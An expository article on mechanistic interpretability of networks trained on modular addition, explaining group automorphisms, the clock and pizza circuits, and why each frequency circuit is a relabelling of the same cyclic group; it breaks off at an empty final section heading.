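# Group automorphisms and the question of which operation a modular-arithmetic network represents

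## Groups, relabellings and the networks trained on them

Modular-arithmetic networks are small neural networks trained to add two whole numbers and wrap the result round at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock face. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs, often study them because the task has a complete mathematical description and the networks are small enough to analyse in detail. They usually find that the trained network places each number on a circle and adds by combining rotations. Researchers have also trained the same sort of network on other finite groups, the family of mathematical objects that includes clock arithmetic.

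Even when the algorithm a network uses is known, it can be unclear which operation the network represents. On a clock with a prime number of hours, the hours can be renamed in certain systematic ways that keep every true sum true. If the network's inner workings have the same symmetry, nothing inside them marks one point on the circle as 1 and another as 3. The network might then represent addition of the numbers its designers had in mind, or only some operation with the same structure. The weights that carry tokens in and answers out may or may not settle the matter. Few people have asked this question about these networks, so much of the relevant argument comes from the philosophy of computation and of mental representation.

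### Groups and their relabellings

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. The rule must be associative, so that (a∘b)∘c equals a∘(b∘c). One member, the identity, must leave every other member unchanged, and each member must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers modulo 7, written Z₇, are the example to keep in mind. The members are 0 to 6, the rule is addition with 7 subtracted whenever the sum reaches 7, the identity is 0, and the inverse of any other member k is 7 − k. This is the whole composition table:

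| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **6** | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Z₇ is cyclic, which means that one member generates all the others. For example, repeatedly adding 1 produces every number in the group. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S₅, which is not cyclic. In S₅, the result of combining two rearrangements can depend on their order.

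Two groups with different members can still have the same composition table once their members are matched up. The University of Maryland's *Math 403 Chapter 6*, a set of lecture notes, compares addition modulo 4 with multiplication modulo 10 on the numbers 1, 3, 7 and 9. If 0 is matched with 1, 1 with 3, 2 with 9 and 3 with 7, every entry in the first table matches the corresponding entry in the second. For example, 2 + 3 = 1 becomes 9 × 7 = 3. A one-to-one matching that carries one group's table onto another's is called an isomorphism. An automorphism is an isomorphism from a group to itself, so it relabels the group's members in a way that keeps the table true.

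Multiplication by 3 does this to Z₇. It sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 to 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. Replace every label in the table above accordingly, headings included, and the result is:

| + | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **3** | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **6** | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
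| **5** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The rows and columns are out of numerical order, but every entry is still a correct sum modulo 7. For example, the old entry 2 + 4 = 6 has become 6 + 5 = 4. The sums stay correct because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b). No two numbers get the same label, because multiplying by 5 undoes multiplying by 3 (15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7).

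Most relabellings do not preserve addition. For example, swapping only the labels 1 and 2 turns the true entry 1 + 1 = 2 into 2 + 2 = 1, which is false. In total, this swap makes 25 of the table's 49 entries wrong.

Automorphisms are therefore rare, and those of modular addition are completely known. The University of Hawaii's *The Groups Of Units In Zm, m>1* proves that the automorphisms of addition modulo m are exactly the multiplications by numbers that share no factor with m. Of the 5,040 ways to shuffle seven labels, only six (multiplication by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6) preserve the addition table of Z₇. Modulo 10 there are only four automorphisms, which send 1 to 1, 3, 7 or 9.

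A prime modulus is special because any label other than 0 can take the place of 1. Modulo 10, the number 5 stands out, being the only nonzero member that gives 0 when added to itself. Nothing in Z₇ stands out like that except 0. Relations between members do survive, of course: whichever label takes the place of 1, its double takes the place of 2. (A looser sort of relabelling, an isotopy, may use different maps for the left input, the right input and the output, and it can change the operation itself.)

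### Groups written as matrices

The word "representation" has two lives here. To a philosopher or a machine-learning researcher it usually means an internal state that stands for something. In group theory it means a way of writing group members as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices does the work of the group's rule. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this second notion to explain networks trained on arbitrary finite groups. Their standard example is the cyclic group of n members, where member a becomes a rotation of the plane:

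$$\rho_k(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(2\pi k a/n) & -\sin(2\pi k a/n) \\ \sin(2\pi k a/n) & \cos(2\pi k a/n) \end{pmatrix}$$

The whole number k is the frequency. Rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b is the same as rotating by the angle for a + b. This still holds when the sum wraps round at n, because n steps make exactly k full turns. So the product of the matrices for a and b is the matrix for a + b mod n.

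A representation is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller ones, meaning that no smaller subspace, apart from the zero point, is mapped into itself by all the matrices. The rotations above are irreducible whenever 2k is not a multiple of n, because no line in the plane then keeps its direction under all of them. A representation by 4×4 matrices that apply one such rotation to the first two coordinates and another to the last two is reducible. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreducible blocks in this way (Maschke's theorem).

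A faithful representation gives each member of the group a different matrix. For Z₇, every frequency from 1 to 6 is faithful. For Z₆, frequency 2 is not faithful, because the member 3 turns the plane through one full circle and so gets the same matrix as 0. The six members share only three matrices.

The character of a member is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the main diagonal. For the rotations it equals 2cos(2πka/n). Chughtai and colleagues prove that the trace of a d×d real representation of a finite group never exceeds d and reaches d only when the matrix is the identity matrix. A character can therefore test whether a member is the identity, and the test is unambiguous when the representation is faithful. Networks use this test to score candidate answers.

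### What the networks receive and return

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for the training task in *Grokking*. They took composition tables of the form a∘b = c, gave each element its own arbitrary token, trained a small transformer on some of the equations and tested it on the rest, which they compare to solving a Sudoku. The network has to learn the properties of each element entirely from the equations in which its token occurs, because the tokens do not show numbers as decimal digits or permutations as rearranged lists. The tables included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, as well as composition in S₅.

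Later experiments kept the task and simplified the network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs for training. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these vectors are the same distance apart, so the encoding does not show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Chughtai and colleagues dropped the transformer's attention layer for their main experiment, trained on 40% of the table of S₅, and tested on the other 60%.

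Whichever version one picks, the network has three parts. The embedding is the set of weights that turns each input token into a vector. Then comes a stage that mixes the two vectors, either one hidden layer or a transformer block. The unembedding turns the last hidden vector into a score, or logit, for each possible output token, and the highest score is the answer. "Hidden computation" will mean everything between embedding and unembedding. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, write the version with one hidden layer as a single formula, here with simpler letters:

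$$f(z \mid x, y) = b(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big)$$

Here x and y are the input tokens, z is a candidate answer and i runs over the m hidden neurons. The left and right inputs contribute lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) to neuron i. ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, uᵢ(z) is the weight from neuron i to answer z, and b(z) is a constant. Tokens appear in this formula only as indices into lists of learned numbers, so renaming a token and moving its entries to match leaves every score unchanged.

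*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) describes a setup in which the embeddings begin as random vectors, which contain nothing about the arithmetic, and training adjusts them. The architecture does not force the input and output ends of the network to match either. Nanda and colleagues kept the embedding and the unembedding as separate matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues also gave the left and right inputs separate embeddings. If all of these matrices place the tokens in matching positions, training has aligned them.

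These networks are also known for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples almost perfectly long before it answers the held-back ones correctly. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the held-back pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

### Three questions in one

Asking which operation a network represents can mean asking for its token table, the complete list of which output token the network gives for each pair of input tokens. Producing the table is routine, since it only requires running the network on every pair (12,769 pairs for modulus 113), and the finished table needs no further interpretation. Wu and colleagues treat this brute-force run as the baseline for checking a network's accuracy, and note that it requires no understanding of the mechanism.

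The token table considerably narrows down which abstract group the network composes in. If the table is that of a group with 113 members, the group is cyclic, because 113 is prime and every group of prime size is cyclic. If the group has four members, there are two possibilities. The Maryland notes distinguish them by counting the non-identity members that combine with themselves to give the identity. Addition modulo 4 has one such member, and multiplication modulo 8 on 1, 3, 5 and 7 has three.

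A network could give all the right answers from a memorised list, without composing anything. When Power and colleagues trained a network on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed to generalise even with 95% of the table in the training set, and they concluded that it had in effect memorised its examples. The claim that a network composes in a group is therefore about its internal computation, and the evidence for it has to come from weights and activations.

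An assignment is a choice of which group element each internal state stands for. Suppose someone has found seven hidden states in a network trained on Z₇, one for each possible sum, and has labelled the states and the tokens 0 to 6 so that every step reads as a correct addition. If all the labels are multiplied by 3 modulo 7, every step still reads as a correct addition, though the state that stood for 1 now stands for 3. By the Hawaii theorem there are six such labellings, and checking sums will not distinguish them.

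The target of an internal state is what the state is supposed to stand for. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, whose *Representations, targets, and attitudes* (1996) built a theory of representational error on it. The same seven states could have days of the week or the rotations of a seven-sided figure as their targets instead of numbers, and an assignment of elements of Z₇ would fit those cases equally well.

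Power and colleagues point out a version of this in their own data. If 0 is left out, multiplication modulo a prime p has the same table as addition modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. For p = 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and labelling each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition modulo 6. Because the tokens are arbitrary, nothing in training distinguishes the two tasks for a network. As support, they report that subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data. That comparison is inexact, because both experiments used modulus 97 and the two tables were not exact renamings of each other, but the algebra does not depend on this result. Two designers could supply identical training data, one intending multiplication and the other addition.

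Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that people have conflated two ways in which it can be unsettled what a system computes. It can be unsettled how physical states group into the abstract states of a computation, or how to interpret those abstract states. The paper discusses computing systems in general. In the imagined Z₇ network, deciding which activation patterns count as the same hidden state would be a matter of grouping, while deciding whether that state stands for 1 or for 3 would be a matter of interpretation. Multiplying the labels by 3 leaves the grouping unchanged.

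## How a network adds by combining rotations

The seven hidden states imagined above could be any seven patterns of activation, but in trained networks they are usually points on a circle, with one circle for each frequency the network uses. Nanda and colleagues first worked out the circuit, the part of the network that works with a single frequency, from the weights of a trained transformer. It is simple enough to follow by hand.

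### From two tokens to seven scores

In addition modulo 7, the inputs a = 3 and b = 5 sum to 8, which wraps round to 1. This example uses frequency k = 1. We write p for the modulus and w for 2πk/p, the angle between one number and the next.

The embedding sends a to the point (cos wa, sin wa). So 3 lands at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 lands at (−0.22, −0.97). The hidden neurons then have to produce the point for the sum, which follows from the addition formulas of school trigonometry:

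$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

For 3 and 5 these give (0.62, 0.78), which is exactly where the embedding puts 1. The unembedding holds a point (cos wc, sin wc) for every candidate answer c. It multiplies the matching coordinates of the two points and adds the results:

$$\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

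The seven scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The correct answer gets the highest score because cosine is largest at zero, and the scores fall equally on both sides of it. Each score is also half the trace of the rotation matrix for a + b − c. The circuit therefore applies the character test for the identity to a + b − c, which is 0 exactly when c is correct.

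### Where the multiplication comes from

The addition formulas multiply a function of a by a function of b. No weighted sum of the two inputs can produce that product, so the multiplication has to come from the nonlinear step in the hidden neurons. Squaring is the easiest case, because (x + y)² expands to include the term 2xy.

Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) from the left input and cos(wb + ψ) from the right. The angles φ and ψ are its input phases, which say how far each wave is shifted. The neuron adds the two waves, squares the total, and contributes to the score of each answer c with weight cos(wc + φ + ψ). Its output phase is thus the sum of its input phases. Writing A for wa + φ and B for wb + ψ, the square expands to

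$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B)$$

Only the last term depends on the sum a + b. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) attribute two fifths of the variation in such a hidden layer to this term and the rest to terms in a − b, 2a and 2b.

The output weights get rid of the rest, provided there are many neurons with different phases. Multiplying the last term by the output weight gives

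$$\cos(A+B)\cos(wc+\varphi+\psi) = \tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c) + \tfrac12\cos\big(w(a+b+c)+2\varphi+2\psi\big)$$

The first piece contains no phase, so every neuron contributes the same amount of it. The second piece changes from neuron to neuron and averages to zero if the phases spread evenly round the circle. Each of the other four terms in the expansion also keeps a leftover phase after the multiplication. If φ and ψ are uniform and independent of each other, all of them vanish, and the average contribution of a neuron is

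$$\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c)$$

These are the scores in the table, halved.

The phase condition is the requirement that the output phase equal φ + ψ. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, the useful piece would average out along with the others. If every output phase were too large by the same angle w, the peak would move by one place, and the circuit would output a + b − 1.

Trained networks meet the condition. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyse networks with small starting weights and separate weights for the left and right inputs. They derive that, as one frequency comes to dominate a neuron, the sum of its two input phases approaches its output phase. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave both inputs the same weights, so that φ = ψ, and trained 512 ReLU neurons on the full table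 for modulus 23. After training, each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost uniformly. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit weights for a two-layer network that reaches 100% accuracy without training, and reports that several training methods approximately find this solution.

### Equal phases, and ReLU

Giving both inputs the same weights has a cost. With φ = ψ there is only one phase to average over, and the output phase 2φ now cancels the phase in the terms ½cos 2A and ½cos 2B. Those terms survive as ¼cos w(2a − c) and ¼cos w(2b − c), which on their own would favour the answers 2a and 2b. Added together they equal ½cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c), so the average contribution becomes

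$$\tfrac12\,\big[1+\cos w(a-b)\big]\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The ranking of the answers is the same as before, but the strength of the signal now depends on how far apart the inputs are. For modulus 7 and k = 1, the extra factor is 2 when the inputs are equal, 0.78 when they are two places apart, such as 3 and 5, and 0.10 when they are three places apart. With an even modulus, two inputs can be exactly opposite each other on the circle. The factor is then zero, and the circuit gives every answer the same score.

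Most trained networks use ReLU instead of squaring. ReLU(x) equals ½(x + |x|), and the x part averages to zero against the output weights. The |x| part does the multiplying. Like squaring, it treats a number and its negative alike. Carrying out the same averages gives

$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos w(a+b-c) \quad\text{for independent phases, and}$$
$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c) \quad\text{for equal phases.}$$

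Replacing squaring with ReLU changes the independent case only by a constant. In the equal case, the signal weakens less when the inputs are far apart, because it is proportional to |cos(x/2)| with ReLU and to 1 + cos x = 2cos²(x/2) with squaring. For modulus 7 and inputs three places apart, ReLU gives 22% of the signal it gives for equal inputs, while squaring gives 5%.

He and colleagues tested this account by replacing the ReLU in their trained network without retraining it. With |x|, x² or x⁴ in its place, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which change sign when x does, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. The waves can also be square. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) works out the same kind of average for ReLU neurons whose weights jump between +1 and −1. The ReLU passes only input pairs for which both waves are positive.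 If the phase condition holds, the average again depends only on the distance between c and a + b.

### The evidence from a trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence that their modulus-113 transformer works by rotations.

The analysis began with the weights and activations, which turned out to be periodic. Frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same wave up to direction, so there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding had noticeable content at only six of them, and the later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. However, a periodic embedding does not show what the network does with its waves.

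They next examined the weights from the 512 hidden neurons to the 113 scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the matrix of these weights with an error below 0.55% of its size. When they projected the neurons' activations onto those ten directions, cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of cos w(a + b − c) over the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

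The third line of evidence came from fitting each neuron with a formula containing only sines and cosines at one frequency, their squares and their products. The formula captured more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. The expansion of the squared neuron above has the same form. For the 44 neurons at frequency 14, the outgoing weights also contained only frequency 14, so the circuits for different frequencies hardly mix.

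These are all measures of fit, and a network could in principle contain such waves but get its answers some other way. The fourth line of evidence, deletion, largely rules this out. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly raised the loss (a penalty for giving the right answer too little probability), while removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the hidden activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network gets by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

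### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether every network that adds on a circle does so in the same way. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared two designs. One had ordinary attention, which mixes information from different token positions using weights that depend on the tokens. The other had attention weights fixed at a constant, so that the two embeddings were simply added. Both designs learned circular embeddings and reached full accuracy.

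They named the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described the "clock". It multiplies the coordinates of the two points, and attention can supply the multiplication. The network with constant attention, they argued, used a different procedure, the "pizza". It takes the midpoint of the two embedded points, which lies inside the circle at

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

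For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4, at 0.62 of the radius, and doubling that direction gives 8, which is 1 modulo 7. For 1 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 0, and doubling gives 0, the correct sum. Opposite directions double to the same angle, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which is why the method is called the Pizza algorithm. The midpoint doesn't determine the sum when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although the three sums differ.

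For the pizza, Zhong and colleagues derive scores of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c), which is the equal-phase ReLU result above without its constant. For the clock, they derive cos w(a + b − c). When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%.

The researchers also devised two measurements to tell the procedures apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the first embedding and in the second. Adding the embeddings treats the two alike, but multiplying their coordinates generally does not. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the correct answer depends mostly on a − b, as it does in a pizza. It was 0.17 for the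 constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, trained networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

In a variant with separate embeddings for the two inputs, Zhong and colleagues found that training often aligns the two circles, though not always exactly. In one network, scores were strongest when the inputs differed by a fixed non-zero amount. The derivation above predicts this. If the left phase leads the right by a constant angle η, the extra factor for squaring neurons becomes 1 + cos(w(a − b) + η). Its peak moves away from a = b, but the correct answer still gets the highest score.

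Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the two designs learn different circuits. They consider all the neurons of one frequency together, before the ReLU acts, and assume that each receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). They prove that, under mild conditions on the phases, the activations for all input pairs can form only two shapes, neither of which is the clock's circle. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the activations form the pizza's flat disc. If the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Because the disc is a flattened image of the torus, the researchers count the two as one family.

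To see which shape training produces, the researchers compared four designs, again with modulus 59. Two were the transformers of Zhong and colleagues. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings and the other placed them side by side. According to the appendix, they trained 703 networks of each design, all with one hidden layer, though the main text reads as if 703 were the total. They recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases responds most when a = b. The recorded pairs clustered along that diagonal in both transformers and in the adding design, but scattered widely in the side-by-side design.

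A statistical distance between the two transformers' distributions, which would be zero if they were identical, was 0.018 to 0.034 depending on the measurement. The distance between either transformer and the side-by-side design was at least 0.17. The researchers also downloaded one "clock" and one "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance in a frequency's neurons, and the disc appeared. In another 100 runs of each design at one, two and three layers, the first layer mostly formed a disc in the transformers and the adding design, and a torus in the side-by-side design. Later layers tended towards a circle.

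This is good evidence against the clock as a description of what ordinary attention passes to the neurons, but weaker evidence that the two transformers are the same. They still differ in gradient symmetricity, where they are 0.78 apart on the same kind of statistical distance, although individual networks overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few neurons in the ordinary transformer already receive a term in a + b, so its attention does some multiplying. They think the older measurements mainly indicate how closely the two input phases match, and the algebra supports this reading. Independent phases produce the clock's scores exactly, even without attention, so those scores don't prove that a network uses a clock-like mechanism.

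The dispute makes little difference to the question of which operation the network represents. With either a disc or a torus, the tokens enter the circuit only as the angles wa and wb, and the circuit ranks the answers by cos w(a + b − c).

Some networks do not form circles at all, which is a more serious limit on the whole account. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy, only 34% passed their test for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The test is strict, since it requires the main directions of variation in the embedding to match pure waves almost perfectly. Still, some of the embeddings that failed plainly had other shapes, such as a line or a curve in three dimensions, and the researchers did not explain those networks.

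### Why one frequency is not enough

In theory, a single clock circuit always ranks the right answer first, but with a large modulus the margin is tiny. For modulus 113, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so a small error anywhere in the network could reverse their order. Larger weights could widen the gap, but weight decay, which Nanda and colleagues used in training, penalises them.

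Adding circuits at other frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answers, because the cosines all peak at c = a + b but differ elsewhere. For modulus 7, the best wrong answers score 0.62 at k = 1, and the circuit for k = 2 gives them −0.22. Together, the two circuits give the right answer 2 and the best wrong answers 0.40, so the gap grows from 0.38 to 1.60. With the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

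There is another reason to combine pizza circuits, which is that each one gives almost no output for some input pairs. For modulus 7, inputs three places apart get a factor of only 0.10 at k = 1 under squaring, but at k = 2 the same inputs are close together on the circle and get 1.62. Zhong and colleagues observed this effect in the constant-attention network. With only one circle of its embedding left, the network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary transformer reached 100% with three.

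Networks vary in how many frequencies they use, and some, including the one He and colleagues trained, use every frequency available. A neuron's final frequency depends largely on its random starting weights.

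## Why each frequency is a relabelling of the same cyclic group

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed contains circuits at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Leaving aside how strong each one is and how many neurons it has, these are five copies of one circuit, with the tokens attached in a different order each time. A circuit at frequency k uses token a only through the angle 2πka/p, and the factor k can just as well belong to the token as to the frequency:

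$$\frac{2\pi k\cdot a}{p} = \frac{2\pi\cdot 1\cdot (ka)}{p}$$

Token a therefore sits in the frequency-k circuit exactly where token ka sits in the frequency-1 circuit. Whole turns make no difference, so ka means ka modulo p. The same goes for b and for every candidate answer c. If S_k(a, b, c) is the score that the frequency-k circuit gives to c, then

$$S_k(a,b,c) = S_1(ka,\,kb,\,kc)$$

The identity covers the hidden neurons too. A neuron that receives cos(2πka/p + φ) from token a receives exactly what a frequency-1 neuron with the same phase would receive from token ka, so its output is the same whether it squares its input or applies ReLU. (The phase φ is a separate matter: as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows, adding a constant to every token only multiplies its wave by a fixed phase.)

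When p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, relabelling each token a as ka mod p is an automorphism. It preserves addition because k(a + b) = ka + kb. It also gives different tokens different labels. If ka and kb left the same remainder on division by p, then p would divide k(a − b). Since p is prime and does not divide k, it would have to divide a − b, so a and b would be the same token.

Renaming the tokens never changes a network's internal computation, but most renamings make some of the answers wrong, as swapping 1 and 2 did in the table for Z₇. Multiplication by k leaves the token table unchanged, because the network answers with the token c for which kc = ka + kb, and that token is a + b.

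### The same sum at three frequencies

In the running example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. At frequency 2 every label doubles, so 3 becomes 6 and 5 becomes 3. The frequency-1 circuit adds 6 and 3 and gets 2, which is the new label of token 1. At frequency 3 the inputs become 2 and 1, their total is 3, and 3 is again the new label of token 1. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
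| **k = 1** | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| **k = 2** | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| **k = 3** | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The right answer wins in every row, but its closest rivals change. They are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2, and 3 and 6 at frequency 3. This is because the tokens stand in a different order round each circle:

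- at frequency 1: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
- at frequency 2: 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3
- at frequency 3: 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2

The closest rivals are the tokens on either side of 1 on the circle. Adding the inverse of k modulo 7 (the number that undoes multiplication by k) to 1 gives one of them, and subtracting it from 1 gives the other. For k = 2 the inverse is 4, since 2 × 4 = 8 leaves remainder 1, so the rivals are 5 and 4. For k = 3 the inverse is 5, so they are 6 and 3.

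Each of these frequencies is sufficient for the task. Wang and colleagues prove that, for an odd prime modulus, the neurons can have any nonzero frequencies. If their phases are random and meet the phase condition, a ReLU network gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

### 112 relabellings and 56 circuits

For p = 113, the multipliers 1 to 112 give 112 automorphisms. For any two nonzero elements, exactly one automorphism carries the first to the second. For example, multiplication by 105 carries 14 to 1, because 14 × 105 = 1470, which is one more than 13 × 113. All of the automorphisms fix 0, but every multiplier except 1 moves every nonzero element, since ka = a would require (k − 1)a to be a multiple of 113.

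Suppose we remove the tokens from a frequency-14 circuit and keep only the 113 points on the circle and the rule for combining them. We can put the tokens back in 112 ways that give a correct addition table, just as there were six ways for the seven hidden states modulo 7. A network that combines several frequencies usually allows fewer such assignments than a single circuit.

The 112 multipliers yield only 56 different circuits. Changing k to −k, which is 113 − k, leaves every cosine as it was and reverses the sign of every sine:

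$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi(-k)a}{p},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi(-k)a}{p}\big) = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi ka}{p},\ -\sin\tfrac{2\pi ka}{p}\big)$$

The two circles lie in the same plane and are mirror images of each other, with the tokens running anticlockwise in one and clockwise in the other. Nothing in the network marks one side of the plane as the front. The scores are also the same, because an angle and its negative have the same cosine. A researcher could therefore report the same circuit at frequency 14 or at frequency 99. For modulus 7, frequencies 4, 5 and 6 mirror 3, 2 and 1, so the three rows of the table above cover every nonzero frequency.

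Counts from trained networks follow the same rule. For modulus 23 there are (23 − 1)/2 = 11 circuits, and the network that He and colleagues trained uses all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes how a neuron's weights concentrate during training on a single frequency and its mirror image.

### When the frequency shares a factor with the modulus

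The proof uses the fact that p is prime only to show that no two tokens get the same label. With a composite modulus n, that step works for frequencies that share no factor with n and fails for the others.

When n = 66 and k = 11, the angle 2π·11a/66 simplifies to 2πa/6, so a token's position on the circle depends only on the remainder of a after division by 6. The 66 tokens therefore map to six points, with eleven tokens at each. Tokens 1, 7 and 13, for example, share a point, and nothing later in the circuit can separate them. Multiplication by 11 modulo 66 still preserves addition, but it has no inverse, so it is not an automorphism. The rotations at this frequency are therefore not a faithful representation of the group. The circuit adds correctly modulo 6 but does not contain a copy of the 66-element group.

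Such circuits are common at this modulus. Modulus 66 has 33 frequencies if mirror images are counted once. Ten of them (1, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 23, 25, 29 and 31) are relabellings of frequency 1, and the other 23 merge elements. Frequency 33 merges the most and distinguishes only even from odd elements.

A merging circuit cannot pick out the answer alone, but several together can. Modulo 66, 40 + 50 = 24. The circuit at frequency 11 works modulo 6. It reduces the inputs to 4 and 2, adds them to get 0, and gives its top score to the eleven multiples of 6 from 0 to 60. The circuit at frequency 6 works modulo 11. It reduces the inputs to 7 and 6, adds them to get 2, and gives its top score to 2, 13, 24, 35, 46 and 57. Only 24 is on both lists. When the network adds the two circuits' scores, 24 receives 2, and the closest rivals, 12 and 36, receive 1.84.

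This follows from the Chinese remainder theorem. If n is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders modulo those numbers determine the remainder modulo n. Combining frequencies 11 and 22 doesn't help, because the remainder modulo 6 determines both circuits' scores and the same eleven candidates stay tied. In general, a wrong answer that is off by e ties with the right one when e times each frequency is a multiple of n. A set of circuits therefore determines the answer if and only if no factor greater than 1 divides n and all of their frequencies.

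Networks use merging circuits. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports a network of 1,024 neurons, trained on addition modulo 15, whose neurons spread almost evenly over all seven frequencies. Three of these (3, 5 and 6) share a factor with 15.

*Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026) tests a network with remainders built into its embedding, which has a separate channel for each prime from 3 to 23. The task is addition modulo a product of two or three of the primes 3, 5, 7 and 11. Deleting the channel of a prime that divides the modulus lowered accuracy by 29 to 88 percentage points. In 77% of configurations, deleting the other channels had no effect distinguishable from zero. The network evidently relied on the channels that the theorem identifies, though it did not have to discover them.

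### Bringing every neuron to frequency 1

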